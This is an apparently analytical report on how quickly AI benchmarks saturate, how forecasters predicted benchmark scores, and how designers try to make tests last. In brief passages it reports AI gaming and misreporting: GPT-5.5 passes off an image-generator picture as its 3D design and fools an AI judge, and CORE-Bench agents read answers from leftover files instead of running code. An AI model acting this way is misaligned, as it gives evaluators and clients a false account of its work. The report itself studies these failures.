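| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
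| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The scores up to July come from the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, and the November scores from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The project counts are calculated from the percentages.

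Import AI reported a score of 16.1% for Fable 5 in early July. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects. Fable 5 would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed all the remaining projects, so the interruption made little difference.

The change of harness mattered more. At launch, each system could spend up to $30 per project. By July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because it was more expensive to run. Models now had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor when needed, and a desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs. The designers also added a second AI agent to criticise the work as a demanding client would. This critic opened the files, took screenshots and compared them with the brief, and the first agent kept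 revising until the critic accepted the work or the money ran out.

The designers say that this loop improved results, so the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% overstates how much the models themselves had improved. But the loop was probably not the main cause of the rise, because GPT-5.5 also had the new harness and scored only 6.3%. If the weaker models of October 2025 would have scored no higher than that with the new harness, it accounts for at most 4 of the 13 points. The rest came from better models, perhaps helped somewhat by Fable 5's larger budget.

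### Why people still do the judging

Human judging is slow and expensive, so the designers tried to automate it. They built an AI judge that opened both pieces of work in the appropriate software and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. They adjusted its strictness until it passed about 3% of the work of four earlier models, as human judges had. When they gave it newer models' work, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for human judges, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%.

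GPT-5.5's work on a bathroom redesign shows how an AI judge can go wrong. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture that was supposed to show its 3D design, but it had made the picture with an image generator. The actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D model and look around inside it to notice this, and current agents are still weak at operating 3D software.

The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it may be useful for tracking relative progress. But if the designers had used its scores, RLI would have looked two to three times closer to being solved than it was.

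### Whether RLI has held up

RLI is still useful after 13 months. The top score is 41.3%, which leaves plenty of room for improvement, and the test separates models better than it did at launch in October 2025, when it couldn't reliably distinguish the best system from the worst. With 240 projects, the current 20-point gap between Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is more than twice what chance could plausibly explain.

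Thirteen months is not long, however. GPQA stayed useful for two years. Its best score at thirteen months was already 73%, though guessing alone would have scored about 25%. FrontierMath's original problems lasted 19 months. RLI would have to remain unsaturated until June 2027 to outlast them.

Recent progress suggests that it may not. A convenient way to extrapolate is to use the odds of success, meaning the number of projects a system completes for each one it fails. The best system's odds nearly quadrupled in four months, from about 0.19 in July to 0.70 in November. If they keep growing at that rate, they will reach 4, equivalent to a score of 80%, in about April 2027, 18 months after RLI's release. Two scores are not much to base a forecast on, and the remaining projects may be unusually hard, but the results so far don't suggest that RLI is as resistant to progress as its launch score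 seemed to imply.

METR's time horizons would not have helped much to predict this, because the Center for AI Safety found that models did as well on long RLI projects as on short ones, or slightly better. Models could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly.

A high score would also leave much remote work untested, because the designers excluded projects that involve talking to a client, working in a team or waiting for results, as in improving a website's search ranking. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on RLI to go along with real usefulness, but say its tasks are too self-contained for a high score to show that AI can do a whole job.

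### SimpleBench and ZeroBench

The maker of the YouTube channel AI Explained released SimpleBench in October 2024. It has more than 200 multiple-choice questions that require everyday common sense. One describes someone putting ice cubes into a hot frying pan over several minutes and asks how many whole ones are left at the end. The answer is none, because they melt, though the question looks like an arithmetic problem. A small group of people averaged about 84%, while the top model, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored about 42%.

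The designers presented SimpleBench as a test on which people without special knowledge beat the best models, and gave no date for when that would change. By early 2026, about a year and a half after its release, the best model scored just under 80%. SimpleBench therefore lasted about as long as FrontierMath, although its questions require no advanced knowledge.

ZeroBench, from February 2025, has 100 questions about images, including some that require careful counting or several steps of visual reasoning. Jonathan Roberts and colleagues chose questions that the leading models got wrong, and all 20 models they tested scored zero. They wanted the test to stay relevant for longer than existing visual benchmarks, but claimed only that it was impossible for the models of the time.

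About a year later, leading models still answered only around one in ten ZeroBench questions on a single attempt. That is slow progress by recent standards and fits the designers' hope. But these results predate the large gains in visual work that RLI recorded later in 2026, so they are poor evidence that ZeroBench is still hard.

### A forecast with a date

Humanity's Last Exam, which Hendrycks and others from the RLI team also worked on, gave a rare dated forecast that models could plausibly exceed 50% by the end of 2025. In July of that year, xAI reported just over 50% for Grok 4 Heavy, but with tools and only on the questions without images. In November, Google reported 41% for Gemini 3 Deep Think on the full exam without tools. The forecast was therefore correct for an easier version of the test and close, but too high, for the full exam without tools, so designers don't always underestimate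 AI progress.

### How typical the famous cases are

People remember benchmarks that fell surprisingly fast, so a list of famous cases may give a distorted picture. Deveci and Ataman surveyed a broader group, the 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used in model announcements up to August 2025. On 25 of them, no model had reached 80%.

Fifteen of those 25 came out in 2025 and eight in 2024. The other two, ActivityNet and EgoSchema, are older tests of video understanding. Deveci and Ataman conclude that models had passed "nearly all" of the benchmarks from before 2025, but their numbers don't support this. Ten of the 25 were from before 2025. Even if all 27 of the benchmarks that models had passed were also from before 2025, models would still have been below 80% on 10 out of 37, or 27%.

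The sample is also biased, because companies choose which benchmarks to report and have an obvious reason to prefer those on which their new model improves. Deveci and Ataman left out more than two hundred other benchmarks, and models may have made less progress on those. The sample can also understate progress, because a benchmark can remain listed as unsolved when companies have stopped reporting results on it. The low scores on ActivityNet, which dates from 2015, may partly reflect a lack of interest.

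Deveci and Ataman thought it "highly plausible" that models would pass many of the 25 benchmarks within one or two years. A year later, models still hadn't passed Humanity's Last Exam by their standard, since Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on it even with tools. Models did pass other benchmarks in this report in the meantime, such as FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-2, and those results fit the prediction better. Testing the prediction properly would require checking all 25.

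### Why young tests say little about survival

The age of an unsolved benchmark shows only the minimum time it will last. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a test of professional work in November 2026 on which "even the best model scores just 12%". Models may need years to solve it, but a low initial score doesn't guarantee that. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 was below 1% at launch, and that test lasted just over five months.

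Counting unsolved benchmarks can therefore be very misleading when designers release more of them each year. Suppose they release 10 in 2023, 20 in 2024 and 40 in 2025, spread evenly through each year, and models solve each one exactly 18 months after its release. At the end of 2025, the 40 from 2025 and the 10 from the second half of 2024 are still unsolved. That is 50 out of 70, or 71%, even though none will last longer than 18 months.

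Looking only at solved benchmarks causes the opposite error. Any test released in 2025 and solved by the end of that year lasted less than 12 months, and the slower ones are missing from the average because they were still unsolved. Recent benchmarks will then seem to be solved faster than older ones even if nothing has changed.

Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a survival study. For each interval after patients join, they calculate how many of those who reached it survived it. Patients who joined recently count towards the early intervals but not the later ones. Someone could do the same for benchmarks by listing all those released in a given year, choosing a threshold in advance and checking each one every six months. The list would have to include obscure tests as well as famous ones, and someone would have to keep running new models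 on tests whose results companies no longer report.

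## Whether outside forecasters did better than the designers

Most designers made no numerical forecasts, but other people did for several of the same tests. Professional forecasters, AI researchers and amateur traders estimated the best score AI would reach by a given date, often with a probability for each range of scores. If AI progress surprised them as much as it surprised the designers, having designed the tests had little to do with the designers' mistakes.

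### MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose group had made MATH, started a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) compares the forecasts for 30 June 2022 with the results. The forecasters expected the best score on MATH to rise from 6.9% to 12.7%, but it reached 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, but the best score was about 68%. They had given almost no probability to scores that high. However, they somewhat overestimated progress on a test of whether image-recognition systems can withstand deliberately altered pictures.

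The forecasters predicted that models would score just over 50% on MATH by 2025. This surprised Steinhardt, who helped create the benchmark and had expected slower progress. Models reached that level three years early.

Timing made the miss on MATH look worse. The 50.3% result, from a Google model called Minerva, came out on the forecasts' target date. Had that date been a day earlier, the forecast would have been too high, because the record was then about 7%. But timing can't explain the whole miss, because Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, gave only about a one-in-four chance that the best score would be above 50.3% even by 2026. Steinhardt had also paid them about $2,500 to predict MATH scores for that year.

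The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reviews a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Some were subject experts, and others were superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments. The table shows the probabilities they had given to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
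| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The AI experts' median forecast for MATH in 2024 was 80%, but the best models scored above 90% by November of that year. These four misses are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than they seem, because all four depend on language models, and anyone who underestimated those would probably have been wrong each time. The participants also expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general.

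Some of the superforecasters' errors came from not knowing the current score. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that their first forecasts of the 2024 MATH score gave only a 5% chance that it would exceed 55%, because they had not accounted for Minerva, which had already scored 50%.

Forecasts for June 2023 were much better. Steinhardt, who had also made forecasts, had given a 41% chance to a score below the actual MATH result of 69.6%, and a 66% chance to a score below the actual MMLU result. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well. But Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. Their median forecast in July 2022 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that combining two existing systems would already have scored 74.2%.

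### Betting on FrontierMath

On Manifold, people bet play money on future events, and the price of an outcome is roughly the probability traders give it. In mid-December 2024, days before OpenAI announced o3, prices in Manifold's *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath* implied about a 20% chance by the end of 2026 and a median year of 2028. By July 2025, traders had raised the chance by the end of 2026 to 57%, and 2026 was the most likely single year. Claude Fable 5 passed 80% in June 2026. Like Epoch AI, the traders had underestimated how soon a result like o3's would come, but they adjusted quickly afterwards.

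A single market price is only a rough guide to what people think. That same July, the market implied an 83% chance of a score of 80% by the end of 2027, while Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2028?* stood at 58%. Manifold's higher threshold explains some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

The Manifold market *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?* stood at 35% in April 2026. Its creator had ruled that only the original FrontierMath would count, even if Epoch added tiers or problems. Fable 5 passed 85% only on Epoch's corrected version of the problems, so the market's outcome depends on whether that version still counts as the original.

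Some of the traders who bet against 85% reasoned correctly that faulty problems left little room above it. But they took the share of faulty problems, 5% or 10%, from the designers' early estimates, which proved far too low. Others relied on Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, from October 2025, which found that 57% of the problems had been solved at least once by any model, compared with 29% in the best single run. One trader, apparently a bot, turned this into a "fundamental wall around 70%" for current AI designs, though Epoch had written only about "today's models".

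### The market on Tier 4

Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31* has a clearer rule. If Epoch releases an updated version of comparable difficulty, the updated version counts. There are other conditions too. For instance, the AI may not cost more than paying people to do the same work, and a named judge, the forecaster Eli Lifland, has the last word. The prices were:

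| Best score by the end of 2026 | February 2026 | 9 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 30% | 1% | 1% |
| 30–40% | 4% | 3% |
| 40–50% | 11% | 8% |
| 50–60% | 23% | 15% |
| 60–70% | 26% | 30% |
| 70–80% | 22% | 27% |
| 80–90% | 9% | 12% |
| 90% or more | 4% | 4% |

In September GPT-6 Astra scored 98%. Only 33 people had traded by May, but they knew something about the subject, and some were discussing the latest results problem by problem.

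The corrections explain part of the traders' error. Their median forecast in May was about 68%, which may have been higher than anyone could score on the original problems. But they also underestimated the models. If they assumed that 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty, their forecast implied that a model would solve about three-quarters of the sound ones, and Astra solved nearly all of them.

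By mid-June, after Fable 5's result, traders on Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* put the chance of a score of at least 80% on Tier 4 at 99%, up from 16% five weeks earlier. Metaculus annulled the Tier 4 part of *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks before September*, possibly because the problems had changed.

### How to measure a surprise

A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For each range *i*, take the probability *p*ᵢ that the forecaster gave it, subtract 1 if the result fell in that range and 0 if it did not, and square the answer. The score is the total:

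*B* = Σ (*p*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)²

where *o*ᵢ is that 1 or 0. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2.

In the Tier 4 market, traders gave 4% to the range that contains Astra's score, which adds (0.04 − 1)², or 0.92, to their Brier score. The other seven ranges add 0.21, so the May forecast scores 1.13, where lower is better. Someone with no knowledge who gave each of the eight ranges an equal 12.5% would have scored 0.875. If the best score had been between 60% and 70%, the traders would have scored 0.61, easily beating the equal split. "Surprised" can therefore be given a measurable meaning, that a forecast scored worse than an equal split.

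Traders on the same site did well on the same test a few months earlier. In October 2025, Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4 by December* gave a 50% chance that the best score would be between 10% and 20%. The best score Epoch had reported by the end of the year was 19%. The traders' forecast across all ten ranges scores about 0.33, where lower is better, while an even spread would have scored 0.90.

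The Brier score rewards honesty, which is why *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes using it to pay participants. Take a yes-or-no question and count only the "yes" term. Someone who believes the chance is *q* but reports *p* expects a penalty of

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term doesn't depend on the report, so the best policy is to report *p* = *q*.

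One bad score doesn't prove that a forecaster is bad, because events with a 4% chance should happen one time in 25. Testing whether forecasters are overconfident requires comparing many forecasts with their results.

### The AI Digest surveys

AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, collected such a set for 2025 through a survey. Its *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) says the survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents. They had mostly heard of it through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the respondents as fairly junior, with 73% reporting some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

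| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These are good forecasts. Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the result, and about 130 to 150 did so for each benchmark. Depending on the benchmark, 70% to 87% of the ranges contained the result. The average over the five benchmarks was 81%, almost exactly the 80% expected from well-calibrated forecasts.

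The largest forecasting error was on Cybench, where some respondents expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, partly because respondents expected scores to climb quickly to about 90%, where they thought the test would be saturated. Epoch AI doubted that faulty tasks had kept scores near 80%, but OpenAI's audit, published soon afterwards, makes that explanation much more likely.

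The forecast for FrontierMath looks perfect partly because two groups of respondents missed in opposite directions. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast before OpenAI announced o3 was around 30% too low, and the median afterwards was around 10% too high. Faulty problems in the benchmark also lowered the score, bringing it closer to the forecast. On the rough assumptions used earlier for those problems, a score of 40.7% means that models were solving between 61% and 71% of the sound ones, so respondents probably underestimated how good the models were at mathematics.

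Epoch's reviewer made the opposite mistake. In May 2025 he or she expected a FrontierMath score clearly above 50% by the end of the year, and thought even 75% was reasonable. This forecast, from inside the organisation that built the test, overestimated the score, while the outside survey was nearly exact. Allowing for the faulty problems, however, the higher forecast was closer to what models could do.

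AI Digest repeated the survey for 2026, and AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives the survey's closing date as 25 January. Manifold copied its Tier 4 question from the survey, so the February prices are a fair guide to what interested outsiders expected at about that time, though the traders and the respondents were not the same people.

### Were forecasts always too low?

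Expert panels that looked further ahead did worse than the 2025 survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presents a panel of AI scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists who make regular forecasts. In 2025, 23% of the panel and 6% of the public predicted that models would saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030. Models saturated it in June 2026. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis, by 2040.

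Late in 2025, the panel forecast the top score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports median expert forecasts of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% almost as soon as the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five. The highest score on a small set tends to be higher than expected, because a lucky run can set a record that unlucky runs can't lower.

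In spring 2026, the panel forecast how long a task a model would be able to complete in 80% of attempts by the end of the year, as measured by METR. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters. METR had already measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

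Even very good forecasters underestimated AI progress in 2026. In August, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviewed ten predictions for the year by Ajeya Cotra, who had come third in the 2025 survey, and concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted. Mathematics was furthest ahead, while video and practical organising were roughly on schedule. Cotra had given a 20% chance that AI could arrange a wedding for 100 guests by the end of the year, and it was still far from being able to.

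Outside forecasters generally made the same error, so the designers were not unusually bad at judging progress. Outsiders did better when they forecast only a year or so ahead and revised their estimates after each new model. People who followed AI closely also tended to do better than good general forecasters. But outsiders had no special insight into when models would master a test, and their figures were usually wrong when Epoch's were.

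One-year forecasts of language-model scores were far too low for 2022, mostly close for 2023, close or slightly too high on some tests for 2025, and too low again for 2026. But nearly all forecasts made several years ahead were too low, and a designer who hopes a test will last for years is making that kind of forecast.

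## What designers changed, and whether it worked

Designers couldn't reliably predict how long their tests would last, but they tried to make them last longer by hiding the questions, issuing new versions, looking for tasks that could get harder as models improved, and paying people to judge the answers. The broadest evidence on whether such choices help comes from a 2026 study by Akhtar and colleagues, which appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

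### Sixty benchmarks and a saturation index

The researchers went through 61 reports that AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They looked for text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports, then added others to cover neglected types, such as tests in several languages. For each of the resulting 60 benchmarks, they recorded 14 properties, including its age, its size and who wrote the questions.

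To measure saturation, they compare the best score on a benchmark, *s*₁, with the fifth-best, *s*₅:

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE

index = e^(−*R*²)

SE is the standard error of the gap between the two scores. If the top five models' scores are close together relative to the noise, *R* is close to 0 and the index is close to 1. The researchers count an index of 0.7 or more as high saturation.

Take MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH. The best model scored 99.2% and the fifth-best 98.2%. To calculate SE, the researchers use the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, so 500 questions count as about 22.4:

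SE = √( (0.992 × 0.008 + 0.982 × 0.018) / 22.4 ) ≈ 0.034

The gap of 0.01 is 0.295 times SE, which gives an index of e^(−0.295²), or 0.92.

If the formula used the full 500 questions instead of the square root of that number, SE would be about 0.007 and the index 0.14, which counts as low saturation. When the researchers tried the full number, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks stayed at the same level on their five-level scale, although the order of the benchmarks changed little. Their main result, that 29 of the 60 were highly saturated, is therefore much less secure than their ranking of the benchmarks by saturation.

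The index also doesn't measure how high the scores are. LiveBench, whose designers regularly replace its questions, has an index of 0.99, but its top models scored only about 79%. These models were hard to tell apart but still had many questions left to solve.

Age and size had the most consistent effects on saturation. Even among benchmarks released in the previous two years, 43% were highly saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. That trend alone could be due to chance, but age also mattered when the researchers analysed all the properties together.

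Bigger tests were less saturated, but partly because of how the saturation index is calculated. If a designer quadruples the number of questions and every score stays the same, the new index is the square of the old one, so 0.70 becomes 0.49. Adding questions reveals smaller differences between models, but it doesn't make the questions harder, so it can't do much to delay models answering nearly all of them correctly.

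Tests written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age. The researchers are cautious about this result because the crowdsourced tests in their sample were older on average. They gave ARC-AGI as one example of a durable expert-made test, but models had effectively saturated its first two editions by March 2026. GPQA, which lasted two years, fits the finding better than FrontierMath Tier 4, which lasted eleven months even though some of the world's best mathematicians wrote it. Experts probably help mainly by writing sound questions, and even that depends on how well other experts check them.

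Using free-response questions instead of multiple choice made no meaningful difference to how long benchmarks lasted. Tests in several languages looked more durable at first, but they were also newer.

### Private and held-out sets

Many designers relied mainly on keeping their test sets private. Akhtar and colleagues wrote in their conference slides that private test sets have "no protective effect" once developers know what kind of questions to expect. Only four of the 60 benchmarks they studied were private, and these were about as saturated as the 56 public ones.

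Four benchmarks are too few to support such a firm conclusion. Even if privacy had worked perfectly and none of the four were highly saturated, 31 of the 60 benchmarks would have been below that level, and four picked at random would all have been among those 31 about 6% of the time. Researchers usually want that probability to be below 5% before they rule out chance, so a simple count couldn't have established a protective effect. Comparing the index values gives somewhat more information, but still not enough.

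Keeping questions private gives better evidence that a high score is real, because models can't learn the answers in advance. But it may not make a test last, since a model that can do the work will score well on hidden questions too. FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3 both kept their scored tasks unpublished, and models saturated both within a year (on ARC-AGI-3, with the more favourable harness).

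*First, do NOHARM* (2025), a medical safety benchmark, published 30% of its cases and withheld the rest. Its designers then built two systems to exploit the published cases, one of them by putting the experts' recommendations into the model's prompt. Both systems were nearly perfect on the published cases and clearly worse on the hidden ones. None of the ordinary models showed this pattern. In a similar check of 47 model configurations, *GIM* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.97 between results on its public and private parts. GPT-5 Pro's results on Tier 4 likewise gave no sign that OpenAI's access to some of the solutions had helped.

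Software tests show a larger gap. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) reports that a method that solved 43% of tasks on SWE-bench did less than half as well on newer issues, where no method solved more than 19% in the main comparison. Familiarity with the code explains little of this gap, since the best system solved 23% of the new issues from projects that SWE-bench had used and 19% of those from other projects. The models may also have memorised the old fixes, or the new tasks may be harder.

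Contamination distorts scores more than rankings. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) compared models' scores on original questions and reworded versions of them, because a model that has memorised a question should do worse when the wording changes. They first tested small models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions, and found that this training had added about 19 percentage points to the models' scores. They then ranked 47 public models on the original questions and again on the reworded ones. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places.

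Those 47 were older models with published weights, so the result may not hold for the leading commercial ones. If it does, contamination matters less for choosing between models than for estimating when a benchmark saturates. A leak that raises every score by ten points doesn't change the ranking, but it puts every model ten points closer to the maximum.

Keeping tests private also has drawbacks. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out that public tests give researchers a shared goal, while private ones require trust in whoever runs them. The argument over OpenAI's ownership of FrontierMath was largely about that trust. Mistakes are also harder to find in private tests. A reader could spot the faulty formula in one of FrontierMath's published problems, but no outsider could check the hundreds that Epoch kept private.

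One compromise is to divide the test. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) has 731 public problems, 276 from the private code of startups, and 858 that its designers are holding back. The held-back problems resemble the public ones but come from different projects, so the designers can later test whether a model has become good at fixing software in general or only the projects it has practised on.

### New versions and lost comparisons

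When models saturate a test, its designers usually bring out a harder one. MMLU led to MMLU-Pro, and ARC-AGI is about to reach its fourth edition. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) calls this "retire-and-replace". A harder test immediately gives scores room to rise again, but each ARC-AGI replacement lasted less time than the one before.

A new version also breaks the record. Nobody can tell from a score of 50% on the old test and 12% on the new one whether the second model is better. The simplest remedy is to run some older models on the new version. Researchers can then link the two tests with the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing that Xiao and Cheng also use:

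*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*))

Here *P* is the chance that a model solves a task, *a* is the model's ability and *b* is the task's difficulty. Suppose a model solves half the old tasks but only an eighth of the new ones. Its odds of success fall from 1 to 1/7, so the new tasks are seven times harder in terms of odds. A later model that solves half the new tasks should have odds of 7 to 1 on the old ones, and so score 87.5% on them.

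This assumes that the tasks within each test are about equally hard and that both tests measure the same ability. The second assumption fails if the new version adds something different, as ARC-AGI-3 did when it replaced puzzles with games. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) describes a broader solution, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. It works because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even in different subjects. Epoch doesn't know whether this is because models have a general ability, like IQ in people, or because companies work on every subject at once.

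Correcting a benchmark can distort comparisons between old and new scores as much as making it harder can. Without Epoch's results for older models on the corrected FrontierMath, the June 2026 jump in scores would have seemed to come entirely from better models.

### Burnham's recipe

In a piece published by Epoch AI in May 2026, Greg Burnham advised designers to stop making the usual kind of reasoning test. Such tests use only text, are easy to grade, take an expert several hours at most, and consist of tasks that experts do better than AI. He thought designers could still find plenty of unsaturated tasks if they gave up at least one of these four features, though this would take more time and money.

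The easiest option was to stop relying on text. At an Epoch staff retreat, Burnham and his colleagues laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave models the instruction manual, and asked in which step each part first appeared. The best models scored about 40%. People seemed to finish in well under half an hour, though Epoch tested this only lightly. Burnham also suggested that ARC-AGI and other video-game tests might count as tests that don't rely on text. Four months later, GPT-6 Astra had a nearly perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, so using pictures or games doesn't by itself keep a test hard.

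A second option is to make the tasks longer. The most attractive benchmarks are ones that designers can make harder without inventing a new kind of task, as with MirrorCode, which can use larger programs. However, length alone isn't enough to keep a benchmark hard. Earlier models scored below 40% on GraphWalks, which requires a model to keep track of a very large amount of text, but Claude Mythos reached 80%.

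Designers can also choose tasks that no person has done. FrontierMath: Open Problems and FrontierMath Erdős take this approach, but such collections shrink as people and AI systems publish solutions. The First Proof project collects open problems and poses them to AI systems. If it gives several models the same new batch on the same day, none can have seen the answers, and the comparison is fair.

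Optimisation tasks have no final answer. AlgoTune measures how much a model can speed up numerical programs, and PostTrainBench measures how well one AI system can train another. The best result on PostTrainBench was 51.1% when Burnham wrote about it, and he saw no reason for progress to stop there. Such a test can still stop distinguishing between models if they all get close to the best possible program, and designers usually don't know where that limit is.

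The fourth option is to set tasks that a computer can't grade. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked Google's AI proofs by the same process as the students', without being told whose they were. Two judges score each solution, using detailed instructions refined over decades. On Epoch AI's podcast, Burnham called this an excellent benchmark that hardly anyone had recognised as one. He suggested doing the same with short-story competitions. His colleague Tom Adamczewski proposed academic peer review, perhaps with AI companies paying for the reviewers' time.

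Human grading has not consistently made benchmarks last. People grade both the Remote Labor Index and GDPval, OpenAI's test of self-contained professional tasks. By spring 2026 models had nearly saturated GDPval, while the best of them completed only about 4% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. The difference must come mostly from the work rather than the grading. GDPval tasks usually require a written document, while Remote Labor Index projects often require things like animations and 3D models, which can be tested because people grade them.

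### Small trials and the race to finish

The podcast's host raised the possibility that a team might spend six months on a test only for models to saturate it before release. Burnham suggested releasing a few of the harder tasks early as a "trial balloon". If models solve them, the team can change course before it has spent most of its money. Adamczewski liked the idea and compared it to open-source software, which developers publish early and keep improving.

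There isn't much evidence yet on how well such trials work. A trial with 20 tasks can't rank similar models, because two models that score around 50% have to be about 31 points apart before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. It can show that current models already solve most of the tasks, which is what the team most needs to know, but not how long the remaining tasks will last.

*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), written by a METR researcher in a personal capacity, argues that this kind of work is becoming impractical. It estimates that timing people on 50 new tasks of 32 hours each would cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of the tasks themselves. That implies more than $300 per hour of work, about three times what GPQA's designers paid. The researcher also feared that models would saturate such tests before they were finished, and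 predicted that by mid-2027 no benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous abilities in the leading models.

Adamczewski expects good tests to become more valuable as they become more costly. In the extreme case described on the podcast, one team would have the only unsaturated test, which would be extremely valuable. Burnham proposed judging the cost of benchmarks against the revenue of AI companies. Benchmarks are cheap on that measure, since a million dollars is a hundredth of one percent of a $10 billion budget, and some of these companies spend several times $10 billion a year. The difficulty is deciding who should pay, because, as FrontierMath showed, problems can arise when a company funds a test that its own models take.

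Building a benchmark quickly enough is harder than paying for it. By November 2026 the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, so the 32-hour tasks in the METR researcher's example would already be too short. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, models will handle tasks about three times as long after another six months. A team starting now would need tasks that take a person more than three working weeks for its test to still be hard on the day it came out. Timing two people on each of 50 such tasks would take at least 12,000 hours and cost at least $1.2 million, even at GPQA's rates.

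Adamczewski said that a bigger team can write tasks in parallel, and guessed that AI had roughly doubled his own speed, though he admitted that people are bad at judging this. Neither helps much with a task that takes a person three weeks, because someone still has to spend three weeks on it. The pessimists are right about tests that depend on human timings, but their case is weaker against tests like FrontierMath Erdős, where the tasks already exist and a computer can check the answers.

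The alternatives also have problems. The METR researcher considered experiments on how much AI helps people, surveys of experts, and outside auditors with access to company information. The experiments can take months, and outsiders may distrust surveys like the one Anthropic ran among its own researchers. In August, Epoch AI expected more testing to be done through repeated case studies in realistic settings, and its favourite example was a real café that an AI agent owns and runs. A test like this covers far more of ordinary work than a set of short questions does, but it is hard to repeat under the same conditions with the next model.

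### Keeping a saturated test

Nadgir and colleagues argue that designers give up on old tests too soon. They studied CORE-Bench Hard, in which an AI agent receives the code and data behind a published scientific paper and has to reproduce its results. Once agents were solving nearly all of the 45 tasks, the researchers read records of what the agents had done. They found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20, where sometimes an agent could read the answer in a file left over from the original study instead of running the code. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to expose such faults.

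The corrected version has 39 tasks and is just as saturated. One agent solved all of them and several others missed only one. Of those that missed one, GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less than GPT-5.4 at high effort. Someone who wants to use AI for this work would learn more from that difference in cost than from another point of accuracy.

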